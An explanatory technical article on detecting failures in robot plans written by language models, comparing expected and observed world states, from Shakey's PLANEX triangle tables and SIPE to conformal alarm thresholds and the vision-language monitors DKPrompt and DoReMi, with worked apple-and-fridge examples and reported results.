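# Detecting failures in language-model robot plans by comparing expected and observed world states

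## How a robot checks a plan while carrying it out

Execution monitoring means checking a plan while a robot carries it out. The robot predicts what the world should look like after an action, performs the action, and compares the prediction with its sensor readings. If the two differ in a way that threatens the plan, the robot stops and plans again. Roboticists built such systems decades before language models existed. Interest has returned because language models now write many of the plans, and these plans can read well even when they will not work.

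A language-model planner is a language model, or a vision-language model (VLM, which takes images and text and outputs text), that turns an instruction into a sequence of robot actions. Its training text contains many descriptions of people putting food in fridges and opening doors before reaching through them, so it can usually produce a reasonable order of steps without training on the robot in question. It can't move the arm by itself. In the simplest arrangement, engineers give the model the instruction, a description or photograph of the room, and a list of skills, which are ready-made low-level routines such as "pick up X". The model returns a sequence of skills, which the robot runs in order.

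Newer systems loosen this arrangement. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes planners that choose one operation and wait for its result before choosing the next. Others send short language commands to a policy, a learned controller that turns observations directly into robot movements. Still others write a whole program, with loops and fallbacks. All of these plans rely on assumptions about what each action will do, and the robot can only find out whether they hold by acting.

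### Why a sensible plan fails

A plan can fail even when every step looks sensible. An apple may slip out of the gripper, or someone may move it after the camera takes its picture. The robot's initial description of the room may also be wrong. *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* (2025) lists, among the failures of a two-armed robot, an apple that the model detected as a tomato. Sometimes the plan itself is bad, with a step missing or two steps in the wrong order.

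An unmonitored plan is much more likely to fail if the surroundings change while the robot carries it out. In *Evaluating Uncertainty-based Failure Detection for Closed-Loop LLM Planners*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested a robot arm on tabletop tasks with plans from GPT-4. The arm completed 70 to 80% of the tasks when nobody interfered, but none when people displaced the objects or got in the way and the robot had no feedback. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, found a similar drop with another arm that used plans from a language model. That arm succeeded in 34 of 60 ordinary trials, but in only 9 of 60 when a person moved an object or swapped it for the wrong one partway through.

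Small risks also compound over a long plan. If each step fails 5% of the time, independently of the others, a 10-step plan succeeds with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%, and a 50-step plan with probability 0.95^50, or about 8%. To finish 50 steps nine times out of ten, the robot would need a failure rate of about 0.2% per step, which is hard to achieve with a gripper.

Checking each step makes the whole plan more likely to succeed. If a monitor detects every failed step, and the robot gets one more try with the same 95% chance, each step succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, and all 50 succeed 88% of the time. If the monitor detects only 80% of failures, the chance that all 50 succeed is 55%. These calculations leave out false alarms and assume that the robot can try again after a failed step, which is usually true if it drops an apple but not if it drops an egg.

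### The loop, and an apple

To compare what it predicts with what it observes, the robot needs both in the same form. A common choice is the predicate, a statement about the world that is true or false, such as on(cup, table). Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it starts, and effects, which it should make true or false. For example, a one-armed robot can open a fridge only if it is standing at the fridge with an empty hand, and the action should make open(fridge) true.

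1. Predict. Apply the action's effects to the current state and leave everything else unchanged. The result is the expected state, the description of the world that should hold if the plan is working.
2. Act. Run the skill.
3. Observe. Turn the sensor data into predicates, a job that goes by the name of grounding. The result is the observed state.
4. Compare. Any difference between the two states is a discrepancy. The component that makes the comparison and raises the alarm is the monitor.
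5. Continue with the next action, or replan from the observed state.

For example, a user tells a one-armed robot to "put the apple in the fridge". The robot starts at the closed fridge with an empty hand, and the apple is on the table. The planner writes six actions: open the fridge, go to the table, pick up the apple, go to the fridge, put the apple in, and close the fridge. The task requires only the first five. On the way back to the fridge, the apple slips from the gripper and ends up on the floor beside the fridge.

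| Action | Expected state | Observed state | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the fridge | at(robot, fridge), open(fridge), on(apple, table) | at(robot, fridge), open(fridge), on(apple, table) | Continue |
| 2. Go to the table | at(robot, table), open(fridge), on(apple, table) | at(robot, table), open(fridge), on(apple, table) | Continue |
| 3. Pick up the apple | at(robot, table), open(fridge), holding(apple) | at(robot, table), open(fridge), holding(apple) | Continue |
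| 4. Go to the fridge | at(robot, fridge), open(fridge), holding(apple) | at(robot, fridge), open(fridge), on(apple, floor) | Replan |
| 5. Pick up the apple (new plan) | at(robot, fridge), open(fridge), holding(apple) | at(robot, fridge), open(fridge), holding(apple) | Continue |
| 6. Put the apple in | at(robot, fridge), open(fridge), in(apple, fridge) | at(robot, fridge), open(fridge), in(apple, fridge) | Continue |
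| 7. Close the fridge | at(robot, fridge), closed(fridge), in(apple, fridge) | at(robot, fridge), closed(fridge), in(apple, fridge) | Done |

In the fourth row, the action was "go to the fridge", and its only effect, at(robot, fridge), came true. A monitor that checked only the effects of the latest action would have missed the discrepancy, which shows up only because the expected state still includes holding(apple) from the row above. The last row has a smaller problem. No camera can see the apple once the door is shut, so in(apple, fridge) is based on what the robot saw one step earlier.

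Lascarides's university lecture *Planning and acting in the real world* distinguishes action monitoring, which checks whether the next action is feasible, from plan monitoring, which checks whether the whole remaining plan is. With action monitoring, the robot continues until something blocks its next action. Plan monitoring can detect problems earlier, and it can also let the robot skip steps that are no longer needed. For example, if someone has already put the apple in the fridge, the robot can go straight to closing the door. Neither method has to react to every discrepancy, since some, such as a spoon that has moved along the counter, don't affect the task.

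Designers also have to choose when the robot checks. Qin and colleagues sort monitors by whether they work before, during or after an action. A check beforehand can reject a proposed step before it does any harm, and a check during the action can stop the motion. A check afterwards can use the full record of the action, but any damage has already happened. In the table, the robot compares states only when an action ends, so it detects the slip only on arrival. A sensor in the gripper could have detected it almost immediately.

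Zheng and colleagues built a simple version of the loop with a VLM as the monitor. The system pairs each subtask with a written description of the expected state. After the subtask, it gives the VLM a camera image and asks whether the description holds. If so, the robot continues. Otherwise, it restarts the whole list from the first action, up to a fixed number of tries. When the VLM's uncertainty about its answer is too high, the robot asks a person instead. Restarting is crude, since our robot would try to open a fridge that is already open, and much of the later work improves on it.

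### When every check passes and the plan is still wrong

The slipped apple is an execution failure because the step was right but the robot did not complete it. A planning failure is a fault in the list of steps. Pacaud and colleagues divide planning failures into five types: the wrong object, the wrong target place or state, the wrong order, a missing step, and steps that contradict each other. The execution failures they describe include a gripper that never closes and one that closes beside the object.

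The loop catches some planning failures by accident. If the planner tells a one-armed robot to fetch the apple before opening the fridge, the robot arrives with its hand full, so the precondition of "open" is false and the monitor raises an alarm. The loop doesn't catch a missing step at the end. If the planner leaves out "close the fridge", the robot confirms every expected effect and leaves the door open. A wrong belief at the start can be worse. Suppose a VLM mistakes a tomato for an apple. If the same VLM also does the observing, it will report in(apple, fridge) when a tomato is on the shelf, and the expected and observed states will agree. *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* has a category for plans that succeed but reach the wrong goal, and found that such plans were common when a VLM wrote the plan directly.

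So detecting a planning failure requires a different check, which compares the plan with the instruction. Guardian, a VLM that Pacaud and colleagues trained, does both kinds of check. For the plan, it receives the instruction, the list of steps and a picture of the starting scene. For each step, it receives pictures from before and after. On the team's own real-robot test set, it correctly classified 89% of plans and 77% of executed steps. The researchers created the faulty plans by altering correct ones, and these faults may be easier to spot than a planner's own mistakes. On RoboFail, an older test set with only 30 plans, Guardian correctly classified 70% of plans.

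### Counting the errors

A monitor can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is an alarm when the plan is in fact on track. A missed fault is a failure for which no alarm comes. Say a robot makes 100 runs, of which 20 fail:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run failed | 15 | 5 missed faults | 20 |
| Run succeeded | 8 false alarms | 72 | 80 |

The monitor judged 87 of the 100 runs correctly. Because 80 of the runs succeeded, a monitor that never raises an alarm would judge 80 correctly. Balanced accuracy accounts for this imbalance by averaging the share of failures and the share of successes that the monitor judges correctly. The monitor's balanced accuracy is (15/20 + 72/80)/2 = (0.75 + 0.90)/2 = 0.825. A monitor that never raises an alarm gets (0 + 1)/2 = 0.50, the same as random guessing would average.

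A monitor's false-alarm rate can be much higher per run than per check. If each check has a 2% chance of a false alarm and the checks err independently, the monitor will interrupt 64% of good runs with 50 checks (1 − 0.98^50).

Monitors on real robots both miss faults and raise false alarms. Qin and colleagues describe an assembly system in which an AI agent supervised a learned policy and took over when the policy stalled. Of 300 toy vehicles, eight came out incomplete, and three of those had a screw that was only partly driven, a fault missed by both the policy and the agent, which had judged the step complete. Guardian's trials show the harm false alarms can do. When Pacaud and colleagues added an off-the-shelf VLM as the monitor, the robot's successes under disturbance rose from 9 to 25 in 60, but in ordinary trials they fell from 34 to 28. A drop of six could be luck, though the count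 fell in all three tasks, and the researchers blame the model's poor ability to tell success from failure. With Guardian, which they had trained on examples of failure, the robot succeeded in 38 trials under disturbance and 44 ordinary trials.

A monitor that misses fewer failures usually raises more false alarms. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor on low-level policies, without a language-model planner, in three simulated and two real tasks. The monitor measures how unfamiliar the camera images are and how much the policy's proposed movements scatter. When it raised an alarm only if both measures were high, it caught 91% of failures and raised no alarm in 65% of successful runs, a balanced accuracy of 0.78. When one high measure was enough, it caught every failure but raised no alarm in just 5% of successful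 runs. Its balanced accuracy was then 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

The remaining measure is detection delay, the time or number of steps between a fault and its alarm. Römer and colleagues instead report the time from the start of the run to the alarm, as a fraction of the longest allowed run. They point out that accuracy or speed alone is easy to game, because a monitor can be accurate by waiting until the last moment or fast by raising an alarm immediately.

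### Where to set the alarm

Comparing predicates gives a yes or a no. Many monitors instead produce a number, such as the distance between a predicted scene and the real one, and someone has to choose the threshold that triggers an alarm. Researchers often set this threshold from successful runs alone, because provoking failures can damage the robot and its surroundings, and there are more ways to fail than anyone can stage. They do this with a technique called conformal prediction. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the general method for using it to spot outliers.

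Record n successful runs that played no part in building the monitor. Note the highest score that each run reached, and sort these n numbers from smallest to largest. Choose the share a of good runs in which a false alarm is tolerable. The threshold is the score of rank

⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For n = 99 and a = 0.1 this is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. A new run sets off the alarm if its score ever rises above that.

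The proof in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) ranks the new run's highest score among the 99 old ones, from lowest to highest. If the new run is a success of the same kind as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. Only places 91 to 100 trigger the alarm, so such a run has a 10% chance of triggering it. The proof holds however the score is calculated.

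The rule becomes coarse when there are few runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026), another study of low-level policies, uses 19 successful runs per task and a = 0.05. The rank is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 scores. With 18 runs, the rank would still round up to 19, which is more than the number of scores, so there would be no finite threshold. Römer and colleagues had ten successful runs for each real task, and with ten runs the lowest tolerance this rule allows is about 9%.

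The guaranteed false-alarm rate is also an average over all the calibration sets that could have been drawn, so the true rate for any particular set can be higher or lower. With 19 runs and a = 0.05, there is a 14% chance (0.9^19) that none of the runs came from the highest-scoring tenth of successful runs, in which case the true rate is above 10%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration examples, which for a = 0.1 typically keeps the true rate between 8% and 12%, but few robotics laboratories have 1,000 successful runs of one task.

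Some monitors change the threshold during the run because scores are often low at the start and higher in the difficult middle. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses the error of a prediction about the scene as its score. Its threshold at each point in the run is the average score at that point in fault-free runs, plus a margin. It omits the small correction that replaces n with n + 1, so it treats its false-alarm rate as approximate.

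The guarantee limits false alarms but does not cover missed faults. A monitor whose score was pure noise would still meet the bound on false alarms, but it would catch failures no more often than it interrupted successes. Römer and colleagues state that their bound concerns the recognition of successes, and that a bound for failures would require examples of failure. Whether the monitor catches any failures depends on the score, which has to be tested on runs that go wrong.

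The guarantee on false alarms holds only if new successful runs resemble the calibration runs. Technically, the old and new runs must be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. A robot that works in the same kitchen, in the same light, with the same sort of apples comes close to meeting this condition. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates monitors for low-level policies without data from tasks the robot has never met. It relies on the observation that successful runs scored much alike on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. In surroundings where those scores differ, the chosen rate a no longer holds.

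## Shakey's plan executor: which differences matter

A monitor that compares the whole expected state with the whole observed state raises an alarm whenever someone moves a spoon, even if the plan doesn't involve the spoon. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) faced this problem around 1970 with Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera, touch sensors and a bar for pushing boxes. Shakey worked in seven rooms joined by eight doors, which it described in about 160 stored statements. A planner named STRIPS wrote its plans, and a second program, PLANEX, carried them out. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes how PLANEX stored each plan with the conditions that had to hold at each step for the rest of the plan to work. During the run, PLANEX checked only those conditions.

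### Working backwards from the goal

The conditions come from a procedure now known as regression. Start with the goal. Take the last action, remove from the list whatever that action achieves, and add whatever it requires. The new list is what must be true just before the last action. Then do the same with the action before it, and so on back to the start. If the list before action i is Kᵢ, then

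Kᵢ = (Kᵢ₊₁ without the effects of action i) plus the preconditions of action i.

There is one further check. If an action would make something on the list false, the plan cannot work from that point.

In the earlier apple example, the one-armed robot has three actions left after it opens the fridge and returns to the table. The goal is in(apple, fridge).

| Action | Requires | Makes true | Makes false |
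|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pick up the apple | at(robot, table), on(apple, table), empty(hand) | holding(apple) | on(apple, table), empty(hand) |
| 2. Go to the fridge | nothing | at(robot, fridge) | at(robot, table) |
| 3. Put the apple in | at(robot, fridge), open(fridge), holding(apple) | in(apple, fridge), empty(hand) | holding(apple) |

Regression gives four lists:

- K₄, the goal: in(apple, fridge).
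- K₃, before "put the apple in": at(robot, fridge), open(fridge), holding(apple). The action achieves the goal, so in(apple, fridge) comes off the list and the action's three preconditions go on.
- K₂, before "go to the fridge": open(fridge), holding(apple). The action takes care of at(robot, fridge) and requires nothing itself.
- K₁, before "pick up the apple": open(fridge), at(robot, table), on(apple, table), empty(hand).

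Some conditions appear on several lists, as open(fridge) does on three of the four here. PLANEX tested each condition with a theorem prover, which was slow, so *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) arranged the conditions in a table that let the program test each one only once per check. Each condition is in the row of the action that needs it and the column of whatever made it true.

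| Needed for | True at the start | Made true by action 1 | Made true by action 2 | Made true by action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | at(robot, table), on(apple, table), empty(hand) | | | |
| Action 2 | – | – | | |
| Action 3 | open(fridge) | holding(apple) | at(robot, fridge) | |
| Goal | – | – | – | in(apple, fridge) |

An action can only use what earlier actions have done, so the upper right of the table is always empty, and SRI named it a triangle table. K₃ is the rectangle formed by the first three columns of the row for action 3 and the row below it. K₂ starts one row higher and has one column fewer. Fikes and colleagues call these rectangles kernels.

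### Continue, skip, retry or replan

After every action, PLANEX looked for a kernel whose conditions were all true, starting with the goal and working backwards. If the goal held, it stopped. Otherwise it ran the action that belonged to the latest true kernel, and if no kernel was true it asked STRIPS for a new plan. Suppose that our robot has just tried to pick up the apple and is still at the table:

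| What happened | Latest true kernel | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The robot has the apple, and someone has moved a spoon | K₂ | Go to the fridge, as planned |
| Someone took the apple from the gripper and put it in the fridge | K₄ | Stop, since the goal is met |
| The apple slipped and landed back on the table | K₁ | Pick it up again |
| The robot has the apple, but the fridge door has swung shut | none | Replan |

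The spoon isn't on any list, so its movements don't matter. Other facts matter only for part of the plan. The predicate on(apple, table) must be true before the first action and should be false afterwards. The door being open matters only until the apple is inside, because this goal doesn't mention the door.

When PLANEX had to replan, it gave STRIPS each kernel as a separate goal, so the new plan only had to bring the robot back to some point in the old one. If the fridge is shut and our robot's only hand is full, it could put the apple back on the table, open the fridge and return to the table. This restores K₁, so the old plan can resume from there.

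Comparing complete states would have raised an alarm in all four cases, but it also creates more chances for perception errors to cause false alarms. If a robot tracks 160 changeable facts and has an independent 0.1% chance of misreading each one, it will misread at least one in about 15% of checks (1 − 0.999^160). With only the four facts in K₁, the figure is 0.4%.

### What Shakey did with it

Fikes worked through a longer example, predicting how the system would behave rather than reporting an actual run. Shakey has to push three boxes together, but its stored description is wrong in three ways: it doesn't show that one box is already beside another, it omits an extra box that stands in the way, and it marks a closed door as open. The robot bumps into the extra box, photographs it, adds it to the description and tries again. It then finds that the first box isn't where it expected, corrects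 the description, and skips a push it no longer needs. At the closed door no kernel is true, so STRIPS plans a detour through a third room. Shakey then returns to the last step of the original plan.

Fikes and colleagues also report a run on the real robot. Shakey was crossing one room to reach another when it found a box blocking the door. The stored plan had blanks in place of particular doors and rooms, so PLANEX could fill them differently and send the robot through a fourth room without needing STRIPS. This is one documented success, and the paper doesn't report how often PLANEX raised false alarms or missed faults.

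PLANEX consulted only the stored description of the world, so a change had no effect until some routine had detected and recorded it. In Fikes's example, the robot learns that the door is closed only when it gets there. The published procedure also has no limit on retries, so if an action keeps failing and nothing in the table changes, the robot will repeat it forever.

The table itself can cause false alarms. In a footnote to *Research and Applications*, SRI's report to NASA for 1970–71, Raphael, Duda and colleagues point out that the table records only the facts STRIPS happened to use to prove a precondition, although other facts might have proved it equally well. If an action requires enough light to see by, and the planner's proof relied on a lamp, the table lists the lamp. The robot will then replan if someone switches the lamp off at noon, even though there is enough daylight.

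Regression also needs a written list of preconditions and effects for every action. Engineers wrote these lists for STRIPS. A language-model planner that returns "pick up the apple" does not supply this list, so someone has to write one for each skill or find another source for the expected state.

### SIPE: the facts arrive by keyboard

SIPE, a later SRI planner that also monitored its plans, kept the reasons for each step inside the plan. It linked each condition that a step achieved to the later step that depended on it, and the condition had to stay true until that later step had run. Wilkins (1984), in *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, reports that the system could often keep most of a plan after an unexpected event and could shorten the plan after a helpful one, but could not cope with drastic changes.

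SIPE's monitor received new information already expressed as predicates. Wilkins (1985), in *Recovering From Execution Errors in SIPE*, explains that a person typed them in at the time, though a program reading the robot's sensors could in principle have supplied them. SIPE compared each reported predicate with the value it expected and deduced what else must have changed. It then added an imaginary action by "Mother Nature" to the plan, with the unexpected changes as its effects, and searched the rest of the plan for steps that those effects would spoil.

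SIPE accepted these reports as true and did not check for other unexpected changes. If someone reported that block A was no longer on block B, the program treated B as still in its old place. Wilkins considered having the robot check, but thought this could take a lot of work unless someone specified which checks were worth making. He called the step from camera pixels to predicates the crucial issue in using such a planner on a mobile robot, and left it for later. Many recent systems use a VLM for this step.

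### Is the plan still the best one?

A plan can still work but no longer be worth following. Fritz and McIlraith studied this problem in *Monitoring Plan Optimality during Execution* (2007), partly because of robot football, where robots observe the field about ten times a second and don't have time to replan after each observation.

They first formalized PLANEX's rule. Their version regresses the full precondition, not just the facts used in one proof, which avoids the lamp problem. They proved that it continues exactly when some remaining part of the plan would still reach the goal, and that it picks the latest such part. The proof assumes that the action descriptions are correct and the current state is known.

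They then regressed the cost of the plan in the same way, along with the costs of the alternatives the planner had considered and rejected. One of their examples is a shopper who can buy goods at either of two markets. Suppose the round trip to the first costs 10 and each item there costs 5, while the round trip to the second costs 30 and each item costs 3. For 5 items, the first market is cheaper, with a total of 35 compared to 45 at the second. If the order grows to 15 items, the plan to visit the first market still works, but it now costs 85, while going to the second would cost 75. A monitor that checks only whether the plan works would miss this change. Theirs stores a cost formula for each option, and when a fact changes, it recalculates only the formulas that depend on that fact.

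Fritz and McIlraith tested the monitor in simulation on nine shopping problems. They solved each one, then changed a price, a quantity or a true-or-false fact, which gave 2,574 cases. The monitor confirmed that the original plan was still the best in 1,785 cases and found that it no longer worked in 105. It called for replanning in the other 684 because an alternative looked better, but replanning showed that the original plan was still the best in 340 of these. The monitor therefore raised a false alarm in 16% of the 2,125 cases where the original plan was still the best. These false alarms arise because the planner uses deliberately optimistic cost estimates for unfinished alternatives. The check was on average about 200 times faster than replanning, and slower in only eight cases. The monitor received the true state every time, so the 16% includes no perception errors.

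### Facts that follow from other facts

Some preconditions are facts that no action changes directly. Whether a robot can reach the fridge, for instance, depends on which doors are open and where the chairs are. Planning researchers write such dependencies as rules called axioms. These complicate regression because "reachable" has to be traced back to the doors and chairs. In *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms*, Little and Muise (2026) found that an exact answer took too much computation except on very small problems. Their method instead finds one set of basic facts that is enough to make the precondition true. It starts with every fact that the relevant rules mention and tries removing them one at a time, leaving a fact out if the remaining ones still make the precondition true.

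The resulting list has the same weakness as Shakey's table. If the robot can reach the fridge through either of two doors, the list may name only one of them, and closing that door will seem to require replanning. Still, in the six sets of planning problems where the full method applied, the lists left out between 25% and 73% of the basic variables as irrelevant at an average step.

To see how much this helps, the researchers ran plans in simulation. In each trial, they picked a random step and changed one basic variable to a different, randomly chosen value. They then checked whether the changed state satisfied the stored conditions for any point in the plan. If it did, the plan could continue from that point, and they counted a recovery. They ran 10,000 trials on every problem in each setting.

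How often the old plan could continue varied widely across the eight problem sets. In a lift-scheduling set, it could continue in 67% of trials on the smallest problem and 48% on the largest. In Blocksworld, where the task is to stack blocks, the figures were 25% and 2%. The average across all eight sets was 37% for the smallest problems and 19% for the largest. Little and Muise conclude that the monitor avoided replanning roughly half of the time, which is higher than either average.

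Some changes do ruin a plan, so a low recovery rate doesn't make the monitor bad. But the recovery rate doesn't separate those cases from the ones where the plan would have worked and the stored list was too strict, so it can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate. The disturbances also differ from those in a kitchen, where dropping an apple changes several facts at once and is more likely at some steps than at others.

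The trials also don't test the effect of sensor errors, because the simulated monitor knows every fact exactly. Regression identifies which facts are worth checking, but a real robot can get those facts wrong. It might fail to see the apple in its own gripper and replan unnecessarily. It might also report holding(apple) after the apple has fallen, in which case K₂ looks true and the robot continues to the fridge with an empty gripper.

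### Letting designers choose

Engineers can also pick the important effects by hand. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) describes a system with no language model that creates, pursues, postpones and drops goals as circumstances change. Its planner breaks large tasks into smaller ones by following methods that people have written. In each action's definition, the designer names the effects that matter, and the planner fills in their expected values. After the action, the monitor compares these values with the simulated world. The researchers call them immediate expectations, because they concern only the action that has just finished. Designers can add them without changing the planner.

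The approach works well when a failure shows up in the action's own effects. In one of the team's two simulations, wind stops a slow drone from entering the next square of a grid. The drone's observed position then differs from the expected one, so the monitor detects the failure immediately and the drone replans its route.

The other simulation shows what such checks can miss. A rescue boat carries tsunami survivors back to base, and waves may knock them overboard on the way. The boat discovers the loss only after delivery, when it compares the number of people it expected to have on board with the number who got off. As with the slipped apple, the earlier checks miss the loss because keeping passengers aboard is not an effect of moving to the next square. When time was unlimited and waves covered at least 10% of the grid, a boat that went back to search saved far more people than one that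 did not. With a limit of 1,000 time steps, the two saved almost the same number. Both boats noticed the loss at the same late point, so the experiment measures the value of going back but doesn't test the designers' choice of checks. Regression would have kept "survivors on board" on the list throughout the trip home, although the boat would still have needed some way to count them.

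## DKPrompt and DoReMi: asking a vision-language model whether the plan is on track

SIPE's monitor depended on a person who typed in what had changed. By 2023, a VLM could do some of this work by answering yes-or-no questions about a camera image, such as "Is the cup inside the cabinet?" Two early systems, DoReMi (2023) and DKPrompt (2024), used such questions to monitor plans. DKPrompt takes its questions from preconditions and effects that engineers wrote, and asks them before and after each action. In DoReMi, a language model writes the conditions, and a VLM checks them several times a second while the robot moves. In both systems a single "no" can trigger replanning, so both depend heavily on the VLM's accuracy.

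### DKPrompt: questions from a planning domain

DKPrompt (Zhang, Altaweel and colleagues, 2024) gets its expected state from a planning domain, a file in which engineers list every action's preconditions and effects, much as they did for STRIPS. This file goes to Fast Downward, a classical planner that searches through possible sequences of actions, so no language model writes any part of the plan. The VLM, GPT-4 in the main experiments, only answers questions about what the robot's camera shows.

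In one of the team's examples, the robot has tried to open a cabinet and must next take a cup out of it. This action has four preconditions. The system uses templates to turn their predicates into questions, which it sends to the VLM with the current image. The system prompts the VLM to answer "yes" or "no" only if it is fairly sure, and otherwise "skip".

| Precondition | Question | Answer | Change to the stored state |
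|---|---|---|---|
| open(cabinet) | Is the cabinet open? | no | Becomes closed(cabinet) |
| inview(agent, cup) | Is the cup in view? | no | Removed |
| inside(cup, cabinet) | Is the cup inside the cabinet? | skip | None |
| handempty(agent) | Not asked, since the simulator supplies the value | – | None |

Two preconditions are now false, so the robot doesn't reach for the cup. The system gives the corrected state to Fast Downward as a new starting point, and the new plan begins by opening the cabinet again. After each action, the system checks the action's effects in the same way.

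A "skip" leaves the stored value as it was, because Zhang and colleagues assume that things rarely go wrong. This avoids some false alarms when the VLM can't see well, but the robot never detects a fault from an unclear image. In Zheng and colleagues' system, the robot instead asks a person if the VLM is too unsure.

The VLM judges only predicates that a camera can show, such as whether a door is open or an egg is in two halves. The simulator gives the robot the true values of a few others, such as whether its hand is empty or a pie is hot. The system assumes that the rest are always true, including that a cup is full and that an appliance is on. The simulator leaves a cup partly empty in 5% of attempts to fill it, and DKPrompt does not check for this failure.

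DKPrompt can also detect problems late, because it asks only about the action that just ended and the one about to start. If the fridge door swings shut while the robot is at the table with the apple, PLANEX replans as soon as its stored description shows the change. DKPrompt would not ask about the door until the robot was in front of it with its only hand full.

### What DKPrompt's trials found

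The team tested DKPrompt in OmniGibson, a household simulator, on five tasks whose initial plans had 4 to 12 actions. The simulator made actions fail at random, including half of all grasps and half of all cuts. One version of the planner used no camera images and assumed every action had worked. It completed 17.1% of runs, averaged over the tasks.

The egg-halving task shows why this figure is so low. The robot has to find a knife, pick it up, find the egg without dropping the knife, and cut. If it can't notice failures, it should succeed about 23% of the time (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5), and it succeeded in 8 of 30 runs. With DKPrompt, it succeeded in 15 of 20.

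Other versions used the same planner and the same VLM but differed in when they asked questions and what they asked. Some asked about the action by name, as in "Did the robot successfully open the cabinet?", while others asked about its predicates. These are the average success rates, from about 100 runs per version:

| When the system asks | About the action by name | About its predicates |
|---|---|---|
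| Before each action | 35.9% | 41.5% |
| After each action | 51.8% | 53.0% |
| Before and after | 54.0% | 66.5% (DKPrompt) |

Every version did much better than the planner without a camera. The advantage of asking about predicates is less certain. It is close to zero in the middle row, and even the 12.5-point gap in the bottom row is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard.

An earlier system built on the same idea provides more direct evidence, because its developers compared the VLM's answers with the truth. *Grounding Classical Task Planners via Vision-Language Models* (2023) found that, in three household tasks, the VLM correctly answered 60 to 79% of questions about an action's effects, but only 30 to 47% of questions about whether the action had succeeded. It correctly answered 53 to 70% of questions about preconditions, compared to 33 to 58% of questions about whether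 the action was possible. With answers this poor, a monitor can be worse than none. In those experiments, a planner with no perception completed more tasks than two systems that asked about actions only by name.

Zhang and colleagues didn't count the VLM's wrong answers, so their results don't show how many of DKPrompt's failed runs were due to false alarms or missed faults. The choice of VLM did affect average success, which fell from 66.5% with GPT-4 to 44.0% with Gemini 1.5 and 33.9% with Claude 3.

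They also had GPT-4 write the plan, and only 3 of 115 runs succeeded. This comparison is weak evidence about language-model planners because, as Merler, Dainese and colleagues (2025) point out in *ViPlan*, GPT-4's plan ran from start to finish without feedback, while DKPrompt could replan.

The evidence from a physical robot is a single demonstration, in which an arm on a wheeled base collected toys in a container. The arm dropped the container, and the system detected this before the next action by asking the vision-language model, "Is the container in a robot's hand?" The planner then sent the robot to fetch another container. Later, the arm failed to pick up a toy aubergine and tried again after two more questions.

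### DoReMi: conditions from a language model

DKPrompt works only if someone has written the planning domain. *DoReMi* avoids this by having the language model that chooses the next skill also write what must be true while the robot performs it. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023) mostly used Vicuna-13B, an open language model. After the model chooses a skill, the system adds the word "Constraint:" and lets the model continue writing. If the robot has picked up a box and its next skill is to walk to a table, the model writes that the robot is holding the box.

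Regression would derive the same condition from a written list of preconditions and effects. DoReMi instead relies on the language model's general knowledge, so it doesn't need the list, but it also can't guarantee that the conditions are right. If the language model leaves one out, the VLM never checks it. Guo and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

While the skill runs, the vision-language model BLIP-2 checks each constraint every 0.2 seconds and answers yes or no. If it answers no, the skill stops, and the language model chooses again with the violated constraint added to its prompt.

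In Guo and colleagues' stacking example, the constraint for "pick the red block" is that the robot is holding the red block, which can't be true until the skill is nearly over. A monitor that checked this from the start would raise an alarm immediately, and Guo and colleagues don't explain how theirs avoids doing so. A later system, *Code-as-Monitor* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024), solves the problem by separating conditions that must hold throughout a step from those that must hold only at its end.

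### Specific questions, asked during the skill

Guo and colleagues compared DoReMi with their version of Inner Monologue, an earlier system that checks only after each skill. Their version used the same VLM to judge whether the skill had succeeded and to describe the scene for the language model. An open description can be accurate but omit information the language model needs to choose the next step. For example, "Several coloured blocks on a black table" leaves out whether the red block is still on the brown one. A yes-or-no question about the two blocks requires the VLM to provide that information.

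In a simulated stacking task, the descriptions seem to have added almost nothing. When the arm's placements were off by up to 3 cm, Inner Monologue succeeded in 75% of runs, compared with 74% for a simpler system that repeated each step until the VLM judged it successful. DoReMi reached 86%, but it differs from Inner Monologue in both what it asks and when, so we can't tell from this result how much each difference contributed.

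The timing of checks affects how soon the robot detects a failure. Suppose the robot takes 10 seconds to carry the apple to the fridge, and the apple is equally likely to slip at any moment. A check on arrival detects the slip 5 seconds late on average. With a check every 0.2 seconds, the average wait for the next check is 0.1 seconds, and BLIP-2 needs less than another 0.1 seconds to answer. Earlier detection also gives the robot less distance to walk back. These figures assume that the VLM gets the first answer right.

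To separate the effect of timing from the effect of answer quality, the team also ran a version of Inner Monologue that received perfect information, but still only at the end of each skill. The table shows success rates in simulation under the strongest disturbances of each kind. The first two rows are for a robot arm, with 48 runs per setting, and the others are for a humanoid.

| Task and disturbance | No monitor | Inner Monologue | DoReMi | Perfect information after each skill |
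|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks, placements off by up to 3 cm | 31% | 75% | 86% | 91% |
| The same, with a 10% chance per second of dropping the block | 21% | 34% | 55% | 64% |
| Walk past unexpected obstacles | 40% | 40% | 90% | 40% |
| Carry a box, with a 4% chance per second of dropping it | 42% | 46% | 94% | 96% |
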